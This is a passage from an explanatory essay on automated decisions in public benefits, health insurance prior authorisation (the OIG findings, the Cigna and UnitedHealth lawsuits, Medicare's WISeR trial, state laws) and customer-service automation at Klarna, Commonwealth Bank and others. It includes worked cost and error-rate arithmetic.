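Automation still made the other faults worse. An official working out 20 averaged debts a day by hand might have noticed how many people had started or lost a job during the year. The staff time needed for each case had also limited the damage a bad rule could do, and without software the department could not have gone from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week.

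### Why approval and denial differ

When health insurers automate prior authorisation or decisions about paying for treatment already given, the software can approve a request, refuse it or pass it to a person. An automatic approval gives the patient what their doctor asked for, and the insurer usually loses money if the approval is wrong. An automatic denial can leave the patient without treatment, and they then have to find out why the request was refused and challenge the decision.

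Suppose a scan costs $800, a wrongful refusal does a patient harm valued at $10,000, and a reviewer who is always right costs $50 a case. Under the handover rule, the software should approve the scan without review only if the chance that it is unnecessary is below 50/800, or 6.25%. It should refuse without review only if the chance that the patient needs the scan is below 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The software would therefore have to be nearly 94% sure that the scan is needed to approve it, but 99.5% sure that it is unnecessary to refuse it.

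An insurer that counts only its own money would reach a different answer. If nobody appeals, a wrongful refusal saves it $800, so it has little financial reason to pay $50 to check whether the refusal was right. The rule therefore cannot be based only on the insurer's finances.

Automatic approval can also harm patients and waste money, because some clinics may learn which wording always gets a request approved and use it for treatment that patients don't need. Random audits can discourage this, and an insurer can recover payments from a clinic that broke the rules, but it is much harder to undo the effects of a denial that leaves a patient without treatment for two months. A system that can only approve requests or refer them to a person avoids automatic denials and still saves work on clear cases.

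### Denied requests that met the rules

The best official evidence on wrongful denials comes from Medicare Advantage, where private insurers cover older and disabled Americans. The government mostly pays them a fixed amount per member, so they keep more when they pay for less care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined denials by 15 of the largest insurers during one week in June 2019.

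Its reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied prior-authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* puts the projection at 1,631 of nearly 12,300 denials that week, or almost 85,000 a year if the week was typical. The estimates come from a sample of 430 denials, which also included denied payments, so the 13% could easily be off by four percentage points either way.

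The 13% figure covers only refused requests. If an insurer refuses 6% of requests and 13% of those refusals are wrongful, it wrongly refuses about 0.8% of all requests. It could accurately advertise that more than 99% of requests were not wrongly refused, yet the number of wrongful refusals across the country would still be large. The Inspector General did not look for wrongful approvals, so the report can't show whether insurers were too strict overall.

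Many of the wrongful refusals occurred because insurers applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules did not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. In other cases, insurers said the documents were insufficient, but the Inspector General's reviewers found them sufficient. Software that followed the insurers' extra criteria perfectly would have repeated the first kind of error in every case.

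The Inspector General also found that 18% of denied payment requests met both Medicare's rules and the insurers' billing rules. Most of those denials came from human error, such as a reviewer overlooking a document, or from systems that insurers had not programmed or updated correctly. The report is evidence against both careless automation and careless manual review, but it did not test whether AI made either problem better or worse.

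### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

Two lawsuits concern how much a human reviewer contributes to a denial. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The system compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered appropriate for that diagnosis. If they did not match, it put the claim in a batch for a company doctor to deny.

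According to internal records ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. No doctor can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone consider whether the unusual test had a good reason.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost tests. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. This is a fair distinction from prior authorisation, but a denied claim can still leave a patient with a bill, which may lead them to avoid the next test. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims against Cigna and allowed others to proceed.

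UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool uses data on earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Families of former members sued the company in November 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care and overrode doctors who thought patients needed it for longer.

The average length of stay can help with planning, but it can be a bad reason to send a particular patient home. If similar patients stayed 17 days on average, many of them needed 20 or more. A patient with an infected wound or nobody at home to help might be one of them, and the tool may have no data on either problem.

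UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that doctors, not the tool, decide on coverage under Medicare's rules. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against the company but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. These two claims rest largely on the company's promise to members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

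Both rulings came before any trial and decided which claims could go forward. Neither established that the denials were wrong or that the company had acted as the plaintiffs allege.

### What appeal rates leave out

The UnitedHealth suit also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. According to the suit, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. In 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

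People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals overstates the share of denials that are wrong, but the number of successful appeals understates how many patients were wrongly refused. Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong, as in the Inspector General's sample. If a tenth of those 130 patients appeal and four in five succeed, the insurer will reverse about 10 denials. Counting only reversals would then give an error rate of 1% instead of 13%.

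Patients may not appeal a denial because they are too ill, do not understand it or pay for the treatment themselves. Some die before the appeal is decided. A clinic may also change its request to something the insurer will accept, which removes the dispute from the figures even if the first request was right.

To measure its real error rate, an insurer would have to choose denials at random and have independent clinicians review the full record, as the Inspector General did. It should also sample approvals. To avoid automation bias, the reviewers should decide before they see the original result.

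### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required much less prior authorisation than private plans. In January 2026 it began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. Technology companies use AI to assess requests for a limited set of treatments, and a qualified clinician must review every denial. The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says the companies began taking requests on 5 January for services provided from 15 January.

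The most informative early results come from Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved at first and the total rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites *The Washington Post*. Of every 1,000 requests, physicians therefore approved about 220 that had not been approved at first, and about 160 remained unapproved.

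Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had failed the first assessment, which is some evidence that they reviewed the requests rather than just signing refusals. It also means that the first assessment was a poor guide to which requests should be refused, and that 220 in every 1,000 patients had to wait for a review that ended in approval. The remaining 160 may include some wrongful refusals, but nobody has published an independent check.

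Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%, but comparing them with WISeR's is not quite fair. Medicare chose the WISeR treatments because it suspected waste, so a good system might refuse more of them. The WISeR results also cover a short period in one state.

Records from other vendors are more worrying. They come from EFF, a digital-rights group that is suing Medicare to obtain them and opposes the way the model works. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Vendors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but many requests took longer, and one had waited 83 days. Clinicians in Ohio reported patients crying in pain while waiting for a decision on a spinal procedure.

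A rushed launch caused some of this. The Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, warned about a month beforehand that its software was incomplete and had not been fully tested. Medicare would not delay, so the company said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Approving every request is the safer way to fail if a system has to go live before it works, but it also makes the early approval figures a poor measure of the software's judgement.

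Medicare pays the vendors from the spending they avert, including by denying requests, but not for denials that are later reversed on appeal. A low quality score reduces a vendor's pay by only 5% to 10%. A vendor that lost 10% could make up for it by denying about 11% more requests of the same value, if none of those denials were reversed. The penalty would have to be much larger to offset the incentive to deny requests.

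Appeals are a weak safeguard here. A clinic can appeal only after it has provided the treatment and submitted a claim, according to DLA Piper (2026), so it has to risk not being paid. If it cancels the procedure instead, it has no claim to appeal. It can resubmit the request, but that takes more staff time and lengthens the patient's wait.

The published approval rates may also leave out requests that vendors dismiss for reasons such as incomplete paperwork. If vendors dismissed 100 of 1,000 requests and approved 84% of the other 900, they would have approved only about 76% of all requests. Rep. DelBene's office (2026) published a letter in June asking Medicare for the number of dismissals and the reasons for them, along with waiting times and appeal rates in each state. These figures would make it possible to judge the model properly.

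Medicare has since begun letting clinics with an average approval rate of at least 80% skip prior authorisation for a year, and the first exemptions went out in June, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). This saves time on requests that would probably succeed. But a clinic's past record can't show whether its next patient needs the treatment, so occasional audits would still be useful.

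The model's effect on spending may be small in its first year. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that relatively few patients use the selected treatments and that most of the spending on them is for one, skin substitutes for wounds. That spending had grown largely because the average price of skin substitutes rose. If price is the main problem, limiting it might save more than checking each patient's request, without making patients wait for approval.

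### What the law asks of a reviewer

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) took effect in January 2025. It allows insurers to use AI in their reviews, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions.

California's law requires the reviewer to consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its output only on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect the software. The law applies to health plans that the state regulates, so it excludes Medicare Advantage, which federal law governs.

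Washington bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying prior authorisation, and Texas, Arizona and Maryland have comparable rules, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. "Sole basis" is a weaker standard than California's list of facts to consider, because an insurer might argue that a doctor who glanced at the AI's recommendation and pressed a button had supplied a second basis.

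California's wording should make a 1.2-second review difficult to defend, but it sets no minimum time. A longer review would not guarantee an independent judgement, since a doctor can spend five minutes reading the AI's reasons for refusal and never open the patient's notes. Regulators could learn more by checking which documents reviewers open, how often they disagree with the software, and how often a second doctor who has not seen the software's recommendation would approve the treatment.

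If the law requires human review only for denials, insurers can still approve requests automatically. This fits the difference in harm between denials and approvals, and it gives insurers a reason to automate the decisions patients want made quickly. It could also leave human reviewers with only doubtful cases, which take longer.

### Where automatic decisions have helped

Since the late 2000s, US federal law has required school districts to match their pupils against lists of households that receive food assistance. Children who match are automatically approved for free school meals, without their parents applying. By the mid-2010s, the Department of Agriculture reported that this reached about nine in ten school-age children in such households.

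The system works well because the benefits office has already checked the family's income and the eligibility rule is simple. If the match fails, perhaps because of a misspelt name, the family can still apply in the usual way. If a match is wrong, the government pays for some extra lunches, but nobody loses a meal or incurs a debt because a parent missed a letter. The nine-in-ten figure measures how many children the system reaches, not how many matches are correct, but it shows that automation can remove an obstacle that had kept eligible children out.

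Insurers could benefit similarly from approving complete requests immediately. A program that could read an attached document would not overlook it through tiredness or haste, and identical requests would get the same answer on the same day. This would prevent some of the human errors the Inspector General found. Requests that failed the checks would go to a clinician, who would have more time for them.

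Software can be useful even in debt recovery. The older Australian system used data matching across millions of records to choose which 20,000 files to examine, and officers then checked whether each mismatch was a debt. The royal commission thought those files had probably already yielded most of the money that people had been overpaid.

Since December 2020, Australia has counted employment income when the employer pays it rather than when the person earns it. Payroll software can now report each payment to the government, and recipients can check the figure before it affects their benefit. For the woman who worked half the year, the record would show A$2,000 on each payday until December and nothing afterwards, so there would be no need to average her income.

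## Company data on cost, staffing and service quality

Robodebt cost the Australian government more than it was supposed to save. Companies that automate customer service seldom risk losses that large, but their savings also depend on what happens to the cases the software can't settle. Call centres are a good place to look for evidence because they time every contact and usually record whether it solved the problem.

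### Software that helps the agent

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines. An AI tool read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

The company couldn't give everyone the tool at once, because it had a limited budget and only two people ran the training sessions. Agents on the same team therefore started in different months, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The economists compared each agent's change in output with the change over the same months among agents without the tool. For example, if agents with the tool rise from 2.0 to 2.4 solved problems an hour while the others rise from 2.0 to 2.1, the estimated effect is 0.3 more solved problems an hour.

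The actual estimate was also 0.3 more problems solved an hour, a gain of 15% on an average of just under two. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats that solved the problem hardly changed. Managers chose who started first, which could have biased the result, but 22 agents the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot improved by a similar amount. With this gain, the company could solve the same number of problems in 13% fewer hours of work.

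The effect varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this is because the software had learned from the best agents' chats, so its suggestions helped novices use those agents' methods but added little for the best agents themselves. The best agents may also have accepted quick suggestions when they could have written better replies. This could make the software's later suggestions worse, since it learns from their chats.

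The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, according to the published abstract by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Agents had little practice with these problems, but the system had enough examples to help. When it had too few examples, it made no suggestion, so agents had to handle the rarest problems alone.

Agents who had used the tool also did better during outages than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from it. In the Polish colonoscopy study, by contrast, doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their centres had started using it than they had before. The call agents who gained most were beginners, who had less skill to lose than experienced agents and more to learn.

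A newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba had less favourable results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not solve more of the customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents. Faster or friendlier service has some value, but reducing repeat calls depends on solving customers' problems.

Both studies measured the effect of software that assists agents, so neither shows what happens when software replaces them. At the American company, agents followed only 38% of the suggestions on average. Some of the suggestions they ignored were probably good, but nobody knows how customers would have fared if every suggestion had gone straight to them. The study also had no data on wages or the company's total number of employees.

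### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations with customers in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats (Klarna, 2024). Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would add about $40 million to its profit that year. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

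The savings estimate is plausible, at about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents, or about $1.45 a conversation if the first month's volume continued all year. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries, which it took as a sign that the assistant was more accurate. But repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up, and one month is a short time in which to tell the difference.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna would invest in human support so that customers could always reach a person, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*. Its pilot for this support had two agents at the time, who worked remotely and logged in when needed. By July 2026 Klarna had resumed recruiting customer-service staff for complex cases,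 according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*.

Klarna kept the assistant and appears to have given it more work, although headlines called the earlier change a reversal. Fini, which sells customer-service software, writes that Klarna equated the assistant's work with that of 853 full-time employees by late 2025. Klarna's total workforce shrank from about 7,000 people in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. In November 2026 the company announced a second assistant, which handles returns and bookings for a small group of early users and drafts emails for them to approve (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*).

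Klarna's experience therefore supports keeping people available for difficult cases, but it doesn't show that automating the simple ones was a mistake, and Klarna hasn't treated it as one.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Crozier (2025) explains in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bot sorted incoming calls. The bank said the bot was reducing the number of calls that staff had to answer.

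The staff's union disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank kept the 45 jobs and apologised to the staff. The bank told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). It also conceded that workloads had risen, according to a newspaper report summarised in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

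Both sides could have been right about the calls, since the bot might have handled some while the total rose for other reasons. But even the bank's figure looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* gives the claimed reduction as 2,000 calls a week. If each call took ten minutes, that would be about 333 hours of work, enough for fewer than ten people working 35 hours each. Each call would have had to last about three-quarters of an hour to occupy 45 people.

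The bank has since automated much more. By May 2026, its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. In July, Bloomberg reported that the bank had shed hundreds of chat workers, many of them contractors near Johannesburg, and was saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Both figures come from unnamed sources in Bloomberg's report, which the Los Angeles Times carried in *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026). The bank replied that it had added more than 140 jobs at Australian call centres in six months.

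The union counted more than 1,000 job cuts across Commonwealth Bank in 2026, while the bank said that over 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles (Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026)). Many of these jobs were in technology, and the cuts should not all be attributed to AI. The union attributed only six of about 120 cuts announced in April to automation, according to The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*.

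The chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote in May that smaller teams would do some work and that "pretending otherwise does not protect workers" (The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*). Events up to August 2025 had suggested that the bank had reached the opposite conclusion.

### Which results become public

Journalists are more likely to cover reversals than successes. If a bank cuts 45 jobs and never needs them back, they have nothing to report a year later. IBTimes UK cites a CNBC figure that about half of the companies that replaced employees with AI had a costly reversal. That share depends heavily on which companies it covers and what counts as a reversal. Klarna would count, even though it still uses the assistant for most of the work it was built to do.

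Companies also have reasons to publicise savings. Klarna was preparing to go public when it talked about doing more with fewer people, and Microsoft both uses and sells customer-service software. These incentives are a reason for caution about the figures below, which come from the Los Angeles Times and IBTimes UK.

| Company | What it or its sources report | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
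| Microsoft | About $750 million a year saved; support staff down from about 50,000 to 40,000 | How much of the fall in staff is due to AI |
| Brink's Home Security | Calls down by about two-thirds; call-centre staff down from about 800 to 400 | Whether the remaining calls take longer |
| Hyatt | Lower spending on simple requests; 30% of in-house support staff in the Americas cut | Hyatt says the job cuts had nothing to do with AI |
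| 1-800Accountant | Expects to spend 50% less on outsourced staff next year and hire more accountants | This is a forecast |
| Ingka, the main operator of Ikea stores | Chatbot handles about 47% of inquiries; many staff retrained as interior-design advisers | How much extra revenue the retraining produced |

The Brink's figures are the most informative about exceptions. Calls fell by two-thirds but staff only by half, so each remaining employee handles about a third fewer calls. If they are as busy as before, an average call now takes about 50% longer. This would fit with software handling the simple calls and employees the harder ones, though the company may also have kept some spare capacity.

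Job losses from automation can be hard to see. Brink's reduced its staff mostly by moving people or not replacing those who left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of call-centre agents leave each year. At that rate, a call centre that stopped hiring would lose half its agents in about nine months without dismissing anyone.

### What a failed call costs

The longer calls at Brink's matter because a company can easily leave them out of its forecast. Suppose a call costs $6 when a person answers it and $0.50 when a bot does, and the bot resolves 70% of calls. A manager might expect an average cost of

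0.7 × $0.50 + 0.3 × $6 = $2.15.

This assumes that a call the bot fails to resolve costs no more than any other and incurs no bot fee. In practice the company pays the bot for every call, and the failures may return as longer calls that cost $9. The average is then

$0.50 + 0.3 × $9 = $3.20.

The company still saves 47%, though it expected 64%. The average cost per call is b + (1 − r) × h, where b is the bot's fee, r is the share of calls it resolves and h is the cost of a call it fails to resolve. At these prices, the bot saves money only if it resolves more than about 39% of calls.

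A failed call might cost $9 for either of two reasons. The caller may be annoyed and have to explain everything again, in which case a quicker handover that passes on the conversation would lower the cost. Or the call may have been difficult from the start and would have cost $9 anyway. In that case a better handover wouldn't help much, and the manager's only mistake was to assume the hardest calls would cost the average amount. A company can tell which reason applies by sending a random sample of calls straight to staff and timing the hardest ones.

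The 70% is also uncertain, because software often counts a conversation as resolved when the customer leaves it. If the bot wrongly marks 10 of every 100 callers as resolved, and they phone again and reach a person, then 40 of the 100 need a $9 call and the average cost rises to $4.10, while the company's report still shows 70%.

Some customers switch to another company instead of phoning again. If one caller in 200 leaves because of the bot, and each would have brought in $300 of profit, the lost profit adds an average of $1.50 to the cost of each call.

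| What the company counts | Average cost per call | Saving against $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed calls cost $6, with no bot fee | $2.15 | 64% |
| Failed calls cost $9, and every call incurs the bot fee | $3.20 | 47% |
| Also, 10 in 100 callers return after a false "resolved" | $4.10 | 32% |
| Also, one caller in 200 leaves for good | $5.60 | 7% |

Human agents also leave problems unsolved. Those in the American study resolved only about 82% of chats before they had the tool. A fair comparison would therefore also add the cost of repeat calls and lost customers to the $6, which would make the bot look better than it does in the last two rows. Few companies publish the necessary figures, namely how many customers come back within a week or close their accounts, with and without the bot.

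A benefits office can't lose claimants to a competitor. If a claimant gives up after talking to a bot, the office saves the cost of a call and perhaps the benefit as well. This would look like a success in its accounts, much as an insurer gains when nobody appeals a wrongful denial.

### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that is just good enough to replace workers but hardly better or cheaper than they were. Automation reduces demand for labour by taking over tasks that people used to do, which they call the displacement effect. It also raises demand through the productivity effect, in which lower costs let companies charge less and sell more, or leave people with money to spend on other things, and so create work elsewhere. So-so automation has a large displacement effect and a small productivity effect.

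The cost example can show both kinds. At an average cost of $3.20, spending on staff falls 55%, from $6 to $2.70 a call, and the total cost falls by almost as much. In the last row, spending on staff falls 40%, to $3.60, and two in five jobs disappear, but the company saves only 7%.

When a bot correctly answers a balance inquiry in ten seconds, it brings a real gain in productivity and saves the customer time, which the company's accounts leave out. But automating a routine transaction with many exceptions can be so-so automation even when the software handles the ordinary cases perfectly, because staff spend so much time on the rest. Making customers do work that clerks used to do, such as finding old payslips, can have the same effect while looking like a saving.

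Even a large saving on each call may create little new work. Commonwealth Bank's reported savings are small next to its latest annual profit of about A$11 billion, so they are unlikely to make banking noticeably cheaper. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, new tasks can also bring people back into work, such as the design advice at Ikea or the work of the extra accountants that 1-800Accountant plans to hire. Those jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones. The accountants will mostly be in the United States, while many of the call-centre workers are abroad.

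### Medical practices

Unlike a bank, a medical practice in the United States is paid partly according to how complex its doctors' notes show each visit to be. An AI scribe that records every problem discussed could therefore raise a practice's income even if it saved no time. The trials described earlier left it uncertain whether scribes save much time.

Suppose a doctor has 4,000 patient visits a year, and with a scribe 10% of them qualify for a payment that is $40 higher. The practice earns an extra $16,000 a year, which insurers and patients pay. If the scribe costs $3,000 a year, the practice gains $13,000 even if the doctor works the same hours. The higher payments are fair if the doctor had been leaving work out of the notes, but unfair if the notes now list problems that the doctor and patient barely discussed. Billing totals would look the same in both cases, so an insurer would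 have to compare recordings of some visits with the bills to tell which had happened.

Small practices also find it harder to save money on office staff. If software takes over 30% of the work of three receptionists, it replaces nine-tenths of one job, which can't be cut exactly. The practice could let one receptionist go and leave the others slightly overloaded, or keep all three and answer the phone sooner. Keeping all three saves no money, but it preserves the unofficial checks that Swinglehurst and colleagues observed receptionists making.

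Whether doctors use saved time for harder cases depends partly on how they are paid. If scribe software saves one minute on each of 20 visits a day, the doctor gains 20 minutes, enough for one long appointment with a patient who has several illnesses or two short ones. A practice that earns a similar amount for each visit has a reason to choose the short ones. To find out how its doctors used the time, the practice would need to compare the length and difficulty of appointments before and after it introduced the software.
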